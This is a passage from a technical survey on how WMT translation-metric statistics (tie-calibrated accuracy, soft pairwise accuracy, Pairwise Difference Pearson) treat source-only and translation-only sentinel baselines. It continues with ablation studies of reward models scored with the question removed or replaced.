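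A shared underlying language model is unlikely to be the main reason some metrics correlate strongly with the source-only sentinel. COMET uses the same language model as the sentinels and also learned to predict human ratings, yet its correlation with the source-only sentinel was 0.375. MetricX-23 uses a different language model and had a correlation of 0.690. Training on MQM scores is a more plausible cause, since the four leading metrics and the sentinels were trained on them and COMET was not. However, the metrics also differ in other ways, and nobody retrained one with only this factor changed.

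Random errors by annotators could explain some of the gap between XCOMET-Ensemble's correlation with the source-only sentinel (0.750) and that of the human scores (0.540), but probably not all of it. An evaluator that measured true quality without those errors would correlate more strongly with the sentinel than the human scores do. If the errors made up 48% of the variance in the human scores, its correlation would be 0.540/√0.52 ≈ 0.75 with the sentinel and √0.52 ≈ 0.72 with the human scores. XCOMET-Ensemble matched the first figure, but its correlation with the human scores was only 0.650.

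XCOMET-Ensemble clearly does more than estimate difficulty. One can use a straight line to remove whatever the source-only sentinel predicts from both the metric's scores and the human scores, then correlate what is left:

(0.650 − 0.750 × 0.540) / √((1 − 0.750²)(1 − 0.540²)) ≈ 0.44

This assumes all three correlations describe the same set of translations. The result is close to XCOMET-Ensemble's correlation of 0.421 by segment. Even if the metric gives difficulty too much weight, it adds a good deal of information about the translations themselves.

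### Long translations

Perrella and colleagues looked for a specific cue by plotting scores against translation length. On Chinese to English, XCOMET-Ensemble almost never gave more than 0.9 to a translation longer than 400 characters, although human annotators had rated many of those translations perfect or nearly perfect. With the three language pairs combined, the pattern appeared in most metrics trained to predict a score, including the sentinels. By contrast, GEMBA-MQM gave its top score to several translations longer than 1,200 characters. So did MaTESe, a trained metric that marks individual errors instead of predicting a score directly.

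Longer translations got lower human scores on average. Long sentences may be harder to translate, and MQM penalties add up, so a longer text can lose more points. A metric that has learned this relationship will be right on average but will score long translations without errors too low.

The plots don't show how the metrics arrive at these scores. The metrics may penalise length directly, or they may be less able to find errors in long texts and give middling scores when uncertain, which is the best way to minimise squared error. BLEURT-20 fits the second explanation fairly well, since its scores for translations longer than 1,000 characters stay between roughly 0.4 and 0.8. In either case, a user who accepts only translations with scores above 0.9 would reject nearly all long ones, including the flawless ones. The harm is smaller when the user compares translations of the same sentence,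 because their lengths are usually similar.

### The case for pooling

Early WMT competitions had no grouping to choose because annotators only ranked translations of the same sentence, up to five at a time. Direct ratings and later MQM gave each translation its own score, which made it possible to compare translations of different sentences. *Ties Matter* reports that WMT traditionally grouped by item, pooled in 2021 and used all three options in 2022. WMT23 went back to pooling for its Pearson correlations on individual translations.

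The WMT21 organisers argued that each form of grouping serves only one practical purpose. Comparing one system's translations of different segments shows a developer where that system makes mistakes, while comparing several systems on the same segment shows which of them handled it best. They did not want to favour either purpose, and pooling let them test whether a metric can score any translation meaningfully, independently of the system and the source. Pooling also provided many more comparisons, making it easier to establish that one metric is better than another.

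Perrella and colleagues recommend grouping by segment but accept that this no longer tests whether an evaluator can judge absolute quality. An evaluator could rank the translations of each sentence correctly and still score a terrible translation of one sentence above an excellent translation of another. They also note that each correlation is then calculated from very few scores, one for each system.

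*Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* explains how such small groups can mislead. Suppose ten systems translate a sentence, nine of them perfectly and one with a trivial error. An evaluator gets a correlation of 1 if it lowers its score for that translation alone, but −0.11 if it lowers its score for one of the other nine instead. This segment counts as much in the average as one where some translations are excellent and others unusable. DiIanni and Deutsch propose taking the differences between all pairs of translations within each segment and computing one correlation over the differences from all segments. Large differences in quality then carry more weight, and the statistic never directly compares translations of different segments. Gao and colleagues nevertheless class it as a form of no grouping, because it combines the differences from all segments in one calculation.

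This compromise does not restore the test of absolute quality either, and some users need such a test. A translation agency that can pay people to check only a tenth of its machine translations has one translation of each sentence and must decide which sentences are most likely to contain errors. A sentence's difficulty is useful evidence for that decision. The test closest to the agency's task groups translations by system, and there the source-only sentinel had a correlation of 0.561 on Chinese to English, while COMET had 0.345. The agency would have done better with the sentinel, which ignores the translations, than with COMET, although the sentinel again had the advantage of training on MQM scores.

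For this purpose, the main problem with a pooled correlation is that it doesn't show how much the evaluator adds to an estimate of difficulty. Reporting the source-only sentinel's result alongside it would allow that comparison. WMT24 included all three sentinels among the metrics it tested.

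## Which agreement statistics rank the ablated baselines low

*Are LLMs Breaking MT Metrics?* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) explains that the WMT24 organisers dropped Pearson correlation to match how people use metrics in practice. They kept pairwise accuracy with tie calibration, which compares translations of the same segment, and introduced soft pairwise accuracy, which compares whole systems. Without the pooled correlation, the evaluation no longer rewarded metrics for predicting difficulty. The source-only and reference-only sentinels finished last of 26 metrics, each with an official score of 0.513. The translation-only sentinel, which ignores the source, still finished 12th (0.650), slightly ahead of CometKiwi (0.640), a reference-free relative of COMET that uses the source.

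### Accuracy that counts ties

Human scores contain many ties, because two translations without errors both get the top MQM score. Kendall's τ, which WMT used at the segment level before 2023, penalises a metric for producing ties and never rewards it for a correct one. *Ties Matter* therefore proposed a version of pairwise accuracy that counts a correct tie as a success:

accuracy = (C + Tₕₘ) / (C + D + Tₕ + Tₘ + Tₕₘ)

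C is the number of pairs that the humans and the metric put in the same order, and D is the number they put in opposite orders. Tₕ counts pairs tied only in the human scores, Tₘ counts pairs tied only in the metric's scores, and Tₕₘ counts pairs tied in both. Perrella and colleagues give an example with four translations that humans score 5, 3, 5 and 5 and a metric scores 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4. Of the six pairs, one is in the same order, two are in opposite orders, two are tied only in the human scores and one is tied in both. The accuracy is (C + Tₕₘ)/6 = 2/6, or 0.333.

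Most neural metrics almost never give two translations exactly the same score, so they would get no credit for ties. Tie calibration solves this by treating two scores as tied if they differ by no more than a threshold ε. For each metric, the tester picks the ε that gives the highest accuracy on the test data. In the example, a threshold of 0.2 ties all six pairs, and accuracy rises to 0.5 because humans tied three of them. This is the metric's highest accuracy, so the tester keeps that threshold even though it removes every distinction the metric made.

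The same calculation gives the score of any evaluator that ignores the translation. The source-only sentinel gives all translations of a segment the same score, so C, D and Tₕ are zero. The formula reduces to Tₕₘ / (Tₘ + Tₕₘ), which is the share of pairs that humans tied. The WMT23 results match this exactly. On English to German at WMT24, the source-only and reference-only sentinels both scored 0.429, which implies that humans tied about 43% of pairs.

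| | Source-only | Random-sysname | BLEU | Translation-only | Best metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, 2023 | 0.231 | 0.409 | 0.520 | 0.562 | 0.604 |
| Hebrew to English, 2023 | 0.428 | 0.428 | 0.442 | 0.483 | 0.586 |
| Chinese to English, 2023 | 0.240 | 0.381 | 0.472 | 0.473 | 0.543 |
| English to German, 2024 | 0.429 | – | 0.431 | 0.517 | 0.542 |

An evaluator that orders every pair at random does better than the source-only sentinel when humans tie fewer than a third of pairs. If t is the share of human ties, the sentinel scores t, while the random evaluator gets half of the other pairs right and scores (1 − t)/2. For Chinese to English the formula gives 0.380, and Random-sysname, which scores translations from the system's name alone, got 0.381. For Hebrew to English, where humans tied 43% of pairs, Random-sysname got the same score as the sentinel, presumably because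 calibration had tied nearly everything.

An accuracy therefore means little without the share of human ties. At WMT24, BLEU scored 0.431, only 0.002 above the 0.429 for tying every pair, and *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff* lists eight more metrics that beat 0.429 by less than 0.01. BLEU contains some information about these translations, since its average Pearson correlation within segments was 0.196. Calibration hides this information because a weak metric gains more by matching human ties than it loses by no longer distinguishing between other translations. The translation-only sentinel scored 0.517, almost four fifths of the way from 0.429 to the best metric's score.

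### Why random noise can raise a metric's accuracy

Calibration can add ties to a metric's scores but cannot break existing ones. This is a disadvantage for metrics such as GEMBA-MQM and MaTESe, which add up penalties for individual errors and so give many translations identical scores. To measure the disadvantage, Perrella and colleagues made a copy of each metric with a tiny random number added to every score. This put tied translations in a random order and left the order of the others unchanged. The copies contain no new information, so a fair test should not rank them above the originals.

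Perrella and colleagues used the Chinese-to-English data from WMT23, where humans tied 24% of pairs. They randomly removed tied or untied pairs to create 13 versions of the test, with human ties ranging from 0% to 68% of pairs, and recalibrated every metric on each version. When human ties were rare, the noisy copies clearly beat the originals. With no human ties, the noisy GEMBA-MQM would have ranked second among the metrics compared, and the original GEMBA-MQM second to last.

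The one-third rule explains the gain. If humans tied fewer than a third of the pairs that GEMBA-MQM ties, a coin toss is right more often than a tie on those pairs. If humans tied more than a third, calibration can restore the original ties by choosing a threshold just larger than the noise. The noisy copy can therefore use whichever option scores higher, while the original can only tie these pairs. Perrella and colleagues found that the best threshold for both original metrics stayed at zero until human ties reached 39%, whereas the thresholds of the other metrics kept changing.

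Deutsch and colleagues, who proposed calibration in *Ties Matter*, anticipated part of this problem. According to Perrella and colleagues, *Ties Matter* showed that the best threshold changes from one test set to another but argued that this does not make the comparison unfair. The noisy copies weaken that argument because they show that calibration helps metrics with fine-grained scores more, even though it sets every metric's threshold by the same rule on the same data.

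Choosing the thresholds on separate data does not fully solve the problem. Perrella and colleagues set aside 20% of the test for calibration and varied the share of human ties in that portion. The ranking changed with that share, and metrics with continuous scores did worse when it differed greatly from the share in the remaining 80%. They still prefer separate data to calibrating on the test itself. In the longer term, they suggest studying what a given score difference means for each metric and fixing the thresholds in advance.

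The translation-only sentinel has continuous scores, so it benefits from calibration. On Chinese to English, its correlation within segments was 0.201, far below MaTESe's 0.325, but its calibrated accuracy was 0.473, close to MaTESe's 0.479. The two statistics also differ in other ways, so calibration may not explain all of the difference between these gaps.

### Soft pairwise accuracy

Ordinary system-level pairwise accuracy treats a near-tie and a clear win alike. If humans slightly prefer system A and a metric scores system B slightly higher, the metric gets no credit for that pair, even though neither difference may mean much. Soft pairwise accuracy compares confidence in the metric's ranking with confidence in the human ranking, rather than marking each pair right or wrong.

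The calculation starts with two systems and their human scores on the same segments. A program finds the difference between the two averages. It then swaps the two systems' scores on randomly chosen segments, recalculates the difference, and repeats this many times (1,000 at WMT25). The p-value is the share of these shuffled differences that favour A at least as much as the real one does. It is close to 0 if A is clearly better, around 0.5 if the systems are level and close to 1 if B is clearly better. The program does the same with the metric's scores. Shayegh and Kazemi write the final statistic as

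SPA = 1 − average of |pᴴ − pᵐ| over all pairs of systems,

where pᴴ comes from the human scores and pᵐ from the metric's. If the p-values are 0.45 and 0.55, the metric gets 0.90 for the pair, although the two orderings differ. If they are 0.01 and 0.99, it gets 0.02. A metric without any information about the systems should average about 0.5, and the source-only sentinel got 0.509 at WMT25.

Soft accuracy barely changes the baselines' scores. Lavie and colleagues calculated both versions on the WMT25 data, and the translation-only sentinel got 0.572 with soft accuracy and 0.573 with ordinary accuracy. The benefit of soft accuracy is that it separated the evaluators into 20 statistically distinct ranks instead of 10.

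It also does little to penalise use of the system cue. The system-average scorer gives every text the human average for its system. It therefore scores the better system higher by the same amount on every segment, so its p-values are all close to 0 or 1. The scorer loses credit only on pairs where the humans were unsure, and even when the human p-value is 0.3, for example, it still gets 0.7.

### LLM judges and the translation-only sentinel at WMT25

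WMT25 used the same two statistics and included the source-only and translation-only sentinels. Lavie and colleagues write that the sentinels rank low "as desired". The table shows averages over the 14 language pairs with references.

| | System level | Segment level |
|---|---|---|
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| Translation-only sentinel | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| CometKiwi | 0.526 | 0.484 |
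| Claude 4 | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| Source-only sentinel | 0.509 | 0.193 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.730 | 0.176 |

The comment fits the system-level results, where the translation-only sentinel had the 37th highest score of 45 evaluators. At the segment level it had the 19th highest, and all twelve general-purpose LLM judges scored below it. On the two language pairs without references, GPT-4.1 scored slightly above the sentinel (0.496 against 0.492), and Anthropic's Claude 4 still scored well below it (0.419).

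Claude 4 can tell which of two systems translates better, yet it scores lower at comparing two translations than a program that never receives the source. Tied scores are a more likely explanation than poor judgment. The source-only sentinel's 0.193 suggests that humans tied only about 19% of pairs, so an evaluator that assigned random numbers would get about (1 − 0.193)/2 ≈ 0.40, which is more than Claude 4 got. An evaluator with real information can fall below the random score if it often gives the same round number, such as 85 or 90, to several translations of a segment.

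Suppose a judge ties 60% of pairs, a quarter of which humans also tied, and orders the other 40% correctly 65% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.41. Breaking its ties at random would raise this to 0.6 × 0.375 + 0.4 × 0.65 ≈ 0.49, even though the judge would be no better at judging translations. Ties do little harm at the system level, because averages over many segments are rarely tied. Adding noise to the WMT25 judges' scores, as Perrella and colleagues did with GEMBA-MQM, would be an easy test of this explanation.

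Ties alone cannot explain why Llama 4 Maverick scored below the source-only sentinel. If calibration considers every threshold, no evaluator can score below the sentinel, since a large enough threshold ties all of that evaluator's pairs too. Missing scores or a restricted search for thresholds may therefore have affected some of the LLM results.

Lavie and colleagues name other possible reasons for the unusual ranking: source texts chosen to be difficult, paragraph-length segments, fewer segments per language pair than before, and more variation in translation quality. Long segments could make the problem with ties worse. A paragraph can contain many combinations of errors, so two human scores are less likely to match, but a judge that gives the whole paragraph one round number may still produce ties. The evidence that longer segments reduce human ties is mixed. Human ties on English to German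 fell from 53% in 2022 to 23% in 2023, when WMT switched that pair to paragraphs, but they also fell from 42% to 24% on Chinese to English, which did not switch.

Some of the worst translations at WMT25 also had faults visible without the source, because several systems wrote in the wrong language, dialect or script. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each evaluator flagged translations that humans had scored below 10 out of 100. They used F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of bad translations that are flagged. For English to Bhojpuri, the translation-only sentinel got 54%, GPT-4.1 got 39% and Claude 4 got 61%. For English to Serbian, where some systems used Latin letters instead of Cyrillic, the sentinel got only 32%, while both LLMs got over 70%.

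The source-only sentinel got an F1 of 76% for English to Egyptian Arabic, almost the same as Claude 4's 77%. Flagging every translation as bad would also give an F1 of 76% if 61% of them were bad, so a score in the high seventies on this pair is little evidence that an evaluator can recognise a bad translation.

### Removing systems tuned on metrics

The translation-only sentinel scored low at the system level partly because of which translation systems took part. Some developers train their systems to score well on automatic metrics, for example by using a metric as the reward. Lavie and colleagues repeated the system-level test without the systems that might have been trained this way, leaving mainly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services. The sentinel's score rose from 0.572 to 0.684, the largest rise of any evaluator, and it moved from 37th to about 30th. COMET rose from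 0.709 to 0.770, while GPT-4.1 fell from 0.849 to 0.840.

COMET's improvement makes sense because a system tuned on COMET will get higher COMET scores than its translations deserve. Presumably nobody tuned a system on the sentinel. But the sentinel uses the same underlying language model as COMET and was also trained to predict WMT ratings, so text that scores high on COMET may score high on the sentinel for the same reasons. If so, the result is evidence that trained metrics rely partly on features of the translation alone. Another possible explanation is that the remaining systems differ more in fluency than the full set did. GPT-4.1's small decline shows at least that the reduced test was not easier for every evaluator.

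Both tests used soft pairwise accuracy, so that statistic alone cannot explain the sentinel's low rank in the official results.

### Pairwise Difference Pearson

Pairwise accuracy gives equal weight to every difference between two human scores, whatever its size. The MQM weights at WMT24 deducted 0.1 points for a minor punctuation error, 1 for any other minor error, 5 for a major error and 25 for an unusable translation. Yet a metric got as much credit for ranking a translation with a misplaced comma below a flawless one as for ranking an unusable translation below it. This helps the translation-only sentinel, because many punctuation errors can be found without the source.

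Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), the compromise that DiIanni and Deutsch propose in *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*, takes the size of each difference into account by computing one correlation over the score differences within all segments. The tester includes each pair in both directions, A minus B and B minus A, so that the order of the systems cannot affect the result. Because the two directions make the average difference zero, the formula simplifies to

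PDP = Σ dₕdₘ / √(Σ dₕ² × Σ dₘ²),

where dₕ is a difference between two human scores and dₘ is the matching difference between the metric's scores.

For example, take two segments with two translations each. The human scores differ by 0.1 on the first segment and by 5 on the second. One metric ranks the first pair correctly and the second incorrectly, with differences of 0.2 and −0.2. Another metric does the reverse, with differences of −0.2 and 0.2. Both metrics have a pairwise accuracy of 50%, but the first metric has a PDP of −0.69 and the second has a PDP of 0.69.

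When every segment has the same number of translations, PDP equals a pooled correlation after subtracting each segment's average from its scores. The subtraction removes the item effect aⱼ in the variance formula and leaves the system effect bᵢ and the remainder. The source-only sentinel therefore gets 0. In the earlier variance example, the system-average scorer still gets 0.38, the same as under ordinary grouping by item.

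DiIanni and Deutsch compared four statistics on English to German at WMT24. The translation-only sentinel's rank among the 26 metrics varied as follows.

| | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with tie calibration | 0.517 | 6th |
| Pooled Pearson | 0.306 | 10th |
| Pearson grouped by segment | 0.298 | 11th |
| Pairwise Difference Pearson | 0.223 | 16th |

To find out why the sentinel falls, DiIanni and Deutsch built artificial metrics that each used the human annotations for one type of error and ignored all others. They then compared the scores that each statistic gave these metrics. The scores from calibrated accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the number of errors of each type and 0.30 with their average penalty, so it mainly favoured metrics for frequent errors. For PDP, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.74. This supports their explanation that the translation-only sentinel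 finds many small fluency errors, which annotators do not penalise heavily.

A second check uses human annotators instead of the sentinels. At WMT23, two more groups of annotators rescored the English-to-German translations. If people judge translations better than metrics do, these groups should rank highest when their scores are treated as two more metrics. PDP ranked them 1st and 2nd, while calibrated accuracy ranked them 5th and 8th. PDP also ranked human annotators higher on Chinese to English. This supports PDP more strongly than the sentinel's drop in rank does, because no one has to decide in advance where the sentinel belongs.

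PDP's main weakness is its sensitivity to outliers. DiIanni and Deutsch replaced one randomly chosen score with an extreme value and found that PDP and the pooled correlation degraded more than the other two statistics. They consider this acceptable because a tester can inspect the data for outliers and limit extreme scores.

That may be too optimistic for a test that contains disastrous translations. Suppose 1% of translations are gibberish and score 25 points below the rest, while the other scores vary within each segment with a standard deviation of 2. Gibberish then contributes about 6.2 to the variance and everything else about 4. A program that only detects gibberish would get a PDP of about √(6.2/10.2) ≈ 0.78 without reading the source. It would gain very little under pairwise accuracy, because only about 2% of pairs include a gibberish translation.

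PDP is also fairly insensitive to favouritism. When DiIanni and Deutsch added the same amount to all the scores of one randomly chosen system, PDP and the pooled correlation fell less than the other two statistics. They count this as an advantage because system-level statistics exist to detect such a bias, but it is a drawback for anyone worried that an evaluator recognises a system by its style.

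### Whether the translation-only sentinel should rank low

A source-only sentinel deserves no credit for comparing translations of the same segment, but a translation-only sentinel deserves some because fluency is part of quality. DiIanni and Deutsch argue that a good statistic should rank metrics that focus on accuracy above metrics that focus on fluency, since a clumsy translation often preserves the meaning. This is reasonable for many uses, but it is a judgment about what matters in a translation. The MQM weights reflect a similar judgment, because annotators choose the severity of an error and the scheme's designers decide how many points to deduct for it.

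Shayegh and Kazemi show how much such a ranking can depend on the choice of systems. They weight the systems so that β, the adequacy share of the variance between systems, reaches a chosen value, and they count each pair of systems by the product of its two weights. Many sets of weights produce the same β, so they pick the set closest to equal weighting.

They tested the method on 11 WMT datasets with altered versions of real metrics. For each metric, they added a known amount of the human adequacy score and subtracted a matching amount of the human fluency score, then checked whether the test favoured the version weighted more towards adequacy. It did so more consistently as β increased. The choice of β also affected the order of real metrics. On the 2023 Chinese to English dataset, versions of XCOMET and MetricX swapped ranks repeatedly as β varied, even though the weights stayed nearly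 equal. On the 2024 English to German dataset, their order was mostly stable.

In the 2024 Japanese-to-Chinese data, no set of weights can move β very far, because nearly all pairs of systems have a similar balance of adequacy and fluency differences. Shayegh and Kazemi also found that removing systems at random changes the ranking of metrics even when β stays the same. The same β can favour adequacy to different degrees in different datasets, so they advise users to write a few pairs of translations that trade adequacy against fluency, decide which translation in each pair they prefer, and adjust β until the test ranks them the same way.

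A low rank for the translation-only sentinel is therefore a poor target in itself, because a tester could achieve it without changing the statistic, by picking systems that are all fluent and differ only in accuracy. Plotting the sentinel's score against β would show how much of its success depends on the mix of systems. Another check could build on DiIanni and Deutsch's artificial metrics. A metric given all the annotated fluency errors and nothing else would score roughly as high as a pure fluency judge could. If the translation-only sentinel scored higher than that, most of the excess would have to come from something other than fluency, such as recognising systems by their style.

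### The change of statistic at WMT26

In 2026, WMT replaced calibrated accuracy with PDP at the segment level and kept soft pairwise accuracy at the system level. *Hy-MT3* (2026), from Tencent's Hunyuan team, reports this change and gives results for ten of the evaluators on eight language pairs. The team was presenting its own evaluator but took these figures from the organisers' findings.

| | PDP, segment level | Soft pairwise accuracy |
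|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| CometKiwi | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The best LLM judges now lead at both levels, whereas in 2025 chrF beat all twelve LLM judges at the segment level. Calibrated accuracy may have penalised LLM judges for tied scores, which would explain the change, since PDP penalises ties much less when the human scores are close. However, the models are also newer, and the organisers changed other parts of the test. Annotators now see three translations at once, and the references come from corrected or automatically selected machine translations (WMT, 2026). Recalculating the 2025 results with PDP would separate the effect of the statistic from the effects of these changes.

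None of the ten evaluators is a sentinel, and WMT's list of planned baselines did not include one. The translation-only sentinel would be more useful to include in this part of the competition than the source-only sentinel, because the source-only sentinel scores 0 on PDP by construction.

The source-only sentinel would also be informative in a new task that WMT (2026) introduced, in which evaluators must decide whether each translation is free of errors. The organisers score this task with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is a Pearson correlation between two sets of yes-or-no labels. If they calculate it over all segments together, an evaluator can again raise its score by predicting which sentences are easy to translate.

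## Reward models scored with the question removed or replaced

A reward model that sees only the question can't distinguish between two answers to it, so the useful ablation is to remove the question and keep the answer, as in the hypothesis-only baselines and the translation-only sentinel.

### Mathematical solutions without their question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tried this on four reward models that estimate the probability that a worked solution to a math problem is correct. One is an outcome reward model, which judges a solution as a whole by its final result. The other three are process reward models, which score every step, and Xu and colleagues used the score of the last step.

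They tested the models by best-of-N selection. A language model writes N solutions to a problem, the reward model scores them, and the tester checks whether the highest-scoring one is correct. The problems came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH500 and OlympiadBench (competition problems), and Minerva Math (university-level science). The reward model scored the solutions with their own question, with no question at all (which the paper calls "question truncation"), or with a question from another problem.

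The table shows the percentage of correct picks, averaged over the four sets. The two Skywork reward models scored solutions written by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the other two scored solutions written by a much weaker 1-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Reward model | N | No selection | Own question | No question | Wrong question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B, process | 4 | 64.4 | 66.2 | 65.3 | 65.0 |
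| | 8 | 64.4 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 |
| | 16 | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork 7B, process | 4 | 64.4 | 65.8 | 65.5 | 63.5 |
| | 8 | 64.4 | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| | 16 | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.5 |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 4 | 24.8 | 31.8 | 29.8 | 25.4 |
| | 8 | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama 8B, process | 4 | 24.8 | 29.5 | 29.1 | 23.1 |
| | 8 | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The Llama rows are more informative. The Qwen model usually solves a problem on the first try if it can solve it at all, so selection adds at most 3 points, and removing the question changes the result by less than 1 point. Differences this small are probably noise. On MATH500, the smaller Skywork model even picked better from eight solutions without the question (86.4%) than with it (84.6%).

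Selecting among eight solutions with the Llama outcome model added 10.4 points. With the question removed, selection still added 7.4 points, or 71% of that gain. The share was larger on GSM8K (14.6 of 20.7 points) than on OlympiadBench (1.9 of 4.7). A random pick among the eight solutions would be a better baseline than the "no selection" figure, because the two may differ if the solver used different sampling settings for each.

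Xu and colleagues conclude that the question matters less than the steps of the solution. This fits the larger Skywork model, whose accuracy at N = 16 was 64.5% when they removed the last half of each solution and 67.2% when they removed the question. But the Llama outcome model at N = 8 scored about the same whichever part they removed, with 32.2% without the question, 32.2% without the first half of the solution and 32.6% without the last half.

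### Why a wrong question does more damage than no question

A worked solution usually repeats the numbers in the question, so a reward model can often find mistakes in the reasoning without seeing the question. Replacing the question with a different one, however, makes the solutions contradict it. If the question is about trains and all eight solutions are about eggs, all eight are wrong answers, and there is no good reason for the reward model to score any of them above the others.

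A perfect reward model would therefore also fail this test, because it would give every solution a low score and its pick would be close to random. The Llama models' fall to between 23% and 25% is roughly what good judgment would produce, and it shows that these models use the question when they have one. This weakens the paper's broader claim that reward models check consistency instead of understanding the problem, since checking a solution against its question is part of judging correctness.

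The same objection applies to a second experiment, in which Xu and colleagues measured how far each change moved the smaller Skywork model's scores, using 32 solutions per question. Removing the question moved the scores least, and replacing its numbers with random ones moved them most, especially on GSM8K. But a solution to the old question is usually wrong for the new numbers, so its score ought to change. This result is good evidence that the model compares details, because a model that checked only whether the question and the solution share a topic would not have reacted to new numbers. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) uses a wider range of substitutes, including similar questions and questions of the same length.

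The drop in score from the right question to no question measures how much the model gains from seeing the question as well as the solution. The further drop with a wrong question shows whether the model detects that the question and solution don't match. Neither drop explains how a model recognises good solutions without seeing the question.

### Three ways an answer can be enough

Suppose the question is "A shop has 3 boxes of 12 eggs, and 5 eggs break. How many are left?" The correct answer is 31. A scorer that receives only the answers could reject a wrong one for three different reasons.

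An answer may restate enough of the question to reveal an error even when the question is removed. "With 3 boxes of 12 eggs and 5 broken, the shop has 36 + 5 = 41 left" is wrong on its face because it says 5 eggs broke and then adds them. Deleting the restated facts tests whether a scorer relies on them. The remaining "36 + 5 = 41" is correct arithmetic and could be the right answer to another question, so a scorer that relied on the restatement would miss the error.

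In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the question an answer reveals. They trained a decoder to predict a numerical representation of the question from the answer alone, using 20,000 questions with four answers each, and tested it on 300 preference pairs covering helpfulness, mathematics and safety. The decoder's prediction was closer to the actual question for the preferred answer than for a stylistic rewrite of it in 87.7% of cases. But it distinguished preferred from rejected answers no better than chance. Good and bad answers apparently reveal the question about equally well, so restating the question does not in itself indicate which answer is preferred. A reward model could still use the restated facts to check the reasoning.

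A wrong answer may also be recognizable without the question. For example, "3 × 12 = 38, and 38 − 5 = 33" contains an arithmetic error whatever the question was. A test can control for this by using wrong answers without internal errors, which a scorer can reject only with access to the question. One such answer is "4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 5 = 43", which would be correct if the shop had four boxes.

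A task can rule out both of these routes from the start. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts that describe a network of points and answers that list the points in some order. A list is correct if it traces a Hamiltonian cycle, a route along existing connections that visits every point once and returns to the start. The list doesn't show which points are connected. A reward model built on a small language model, Pythia-1B, still chose correctly in 98.0% of test pairs, which suggests that it used the prompt. A response-only baseline near 50% would confirm this by excluding the possibility that correct lists share a recognizable pattern.

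The third explanation is that the data carry a cue unrelated to correctness. For example, one program may have written all the correct egg answers and ended each with "Final answer:", while another program wrote the wrong ones. Rewriting both answers in the same style would remove this cue, but deleting restated facts or correcting the arithmetic would not. Razin and colleagues compared two kinds of reward model on paraphrased and translated answers. Models that compute the reward from a language model's own word probabilities usually did worse on these answers than models with a separate output layer, so the first kind probably relied more on exact wording. Paraphrasing doesn't remove cues in the content, such as irrelevant details that appear mainly in bad answers, but testing on data produced in a different way can expose them.

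Xu and colleagues' results could come from any mixture of the three. The first two are legitimate ways to judge a solution, so the 71% figure does not measure how much the outcome model depends on shortcuts.

### Splitting a reward into two parts

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, try to measure a model's dependence on the answer alone by splitting its reward into two parts:

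r(x, y) = r₁(x, y) + r₂(y)

Here x is the prompt and y is the response. The prompt-free part r₂ stays the same whatever the prompt is, and the prompt-related part r₁ contains the rest. Because preferences depend only on the gap between two responses, Mao and colleagues split the gap Δr in the same way, into Δr₁ + Δr₂. They define the prompt-free gap Δr₂ as the number for which

average over prompts of σ(Δr − Δr₂) = 1/2.

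After subtracting Δr₂, the model favors neither response on average across prompts. If two responses have gaps of 3, 1 and −1 under three equally likely prompts, the prompt-free gap is 1, because σ(2), σ(0) and σ(−2) average 0.5. If the real prompt is the one with a gap of 3, the prompt-related gap is 3 − 1 = 2. In practice, the average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to lead to these two responses, and a program finds Δr₂ by repeatedly halving the range in which it can lie.

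Ordinary training does little to limit the part of the reward that doesn't depend on the prompt. Each pair of responses normally appears with only one prompt, so the model can lower its training loss by widening the reward gap between them without using the prompt. Mao and colleagues tested the reward model QRM-Llama3-8B on pairs from two of its training datasets, replacing each prompt with a random one from the same data. The reward gaps stayed centred on their original values.

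This seems to contradict the mathematics results, where a wrong question made selection useless, but two differences between the tests could explain it. QRM had already trained on these pairs, so it may have memorised which response won. The candidates in a best-of-N test also come from a single solver and are similar in style, whereas responses in general preference data may differ in obvious ways that are visible whatever the prompt.

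Mao and colleagues also built training data on which a response-only scorer cannot succeed. They took half of the pairs in a preference dataset called SHP and copied each one with an extra instruction and the label reversed. The instruction asked for a response "as short as possible" if the originally preferred response was the longer one, and for the longest possible response otherwise. A scorer that ignores the prompt ranks the responses the same way in the original and the copy, so it is right on exactly one of them.

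Mao and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on the mixture and tested it on RewardBench, a standard set of preference pairs. It averaged 46.4%, compared with 52.0% after training on the original pairs alone. So the model did not keep the two sets of preferences apart, although the added instruction made this possible. When they changed the training to favour pairs with a small or negative prompt-free gap, the average after training on the mixture rose to 51.6%. On ordinary preference data, the same method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 72% to 82%.

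These gains suggest that reducing a reward model's prompt-free preference helps, but not that all of that preference is bias. An answer containing "3 × 12 = 38" deserves a lower score under almost any prompt, and the formula puts that penalty in r₂ along with any preference for length. Mao and colleagues also warn that an additive split may not suit every reward model, so the two parts may not match their true values. They therefore use the split to choose training examples rather than using r₁ alone as a score.

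### Removing an input before training or only at test time

Every ablation so far in this section removed or replaced the question after training. A low score could mean that the model needed the question, or that it had never been trained on an input without one. Retraining on the altered inputs avoids this problem because the model can learn to use whatever input remains.

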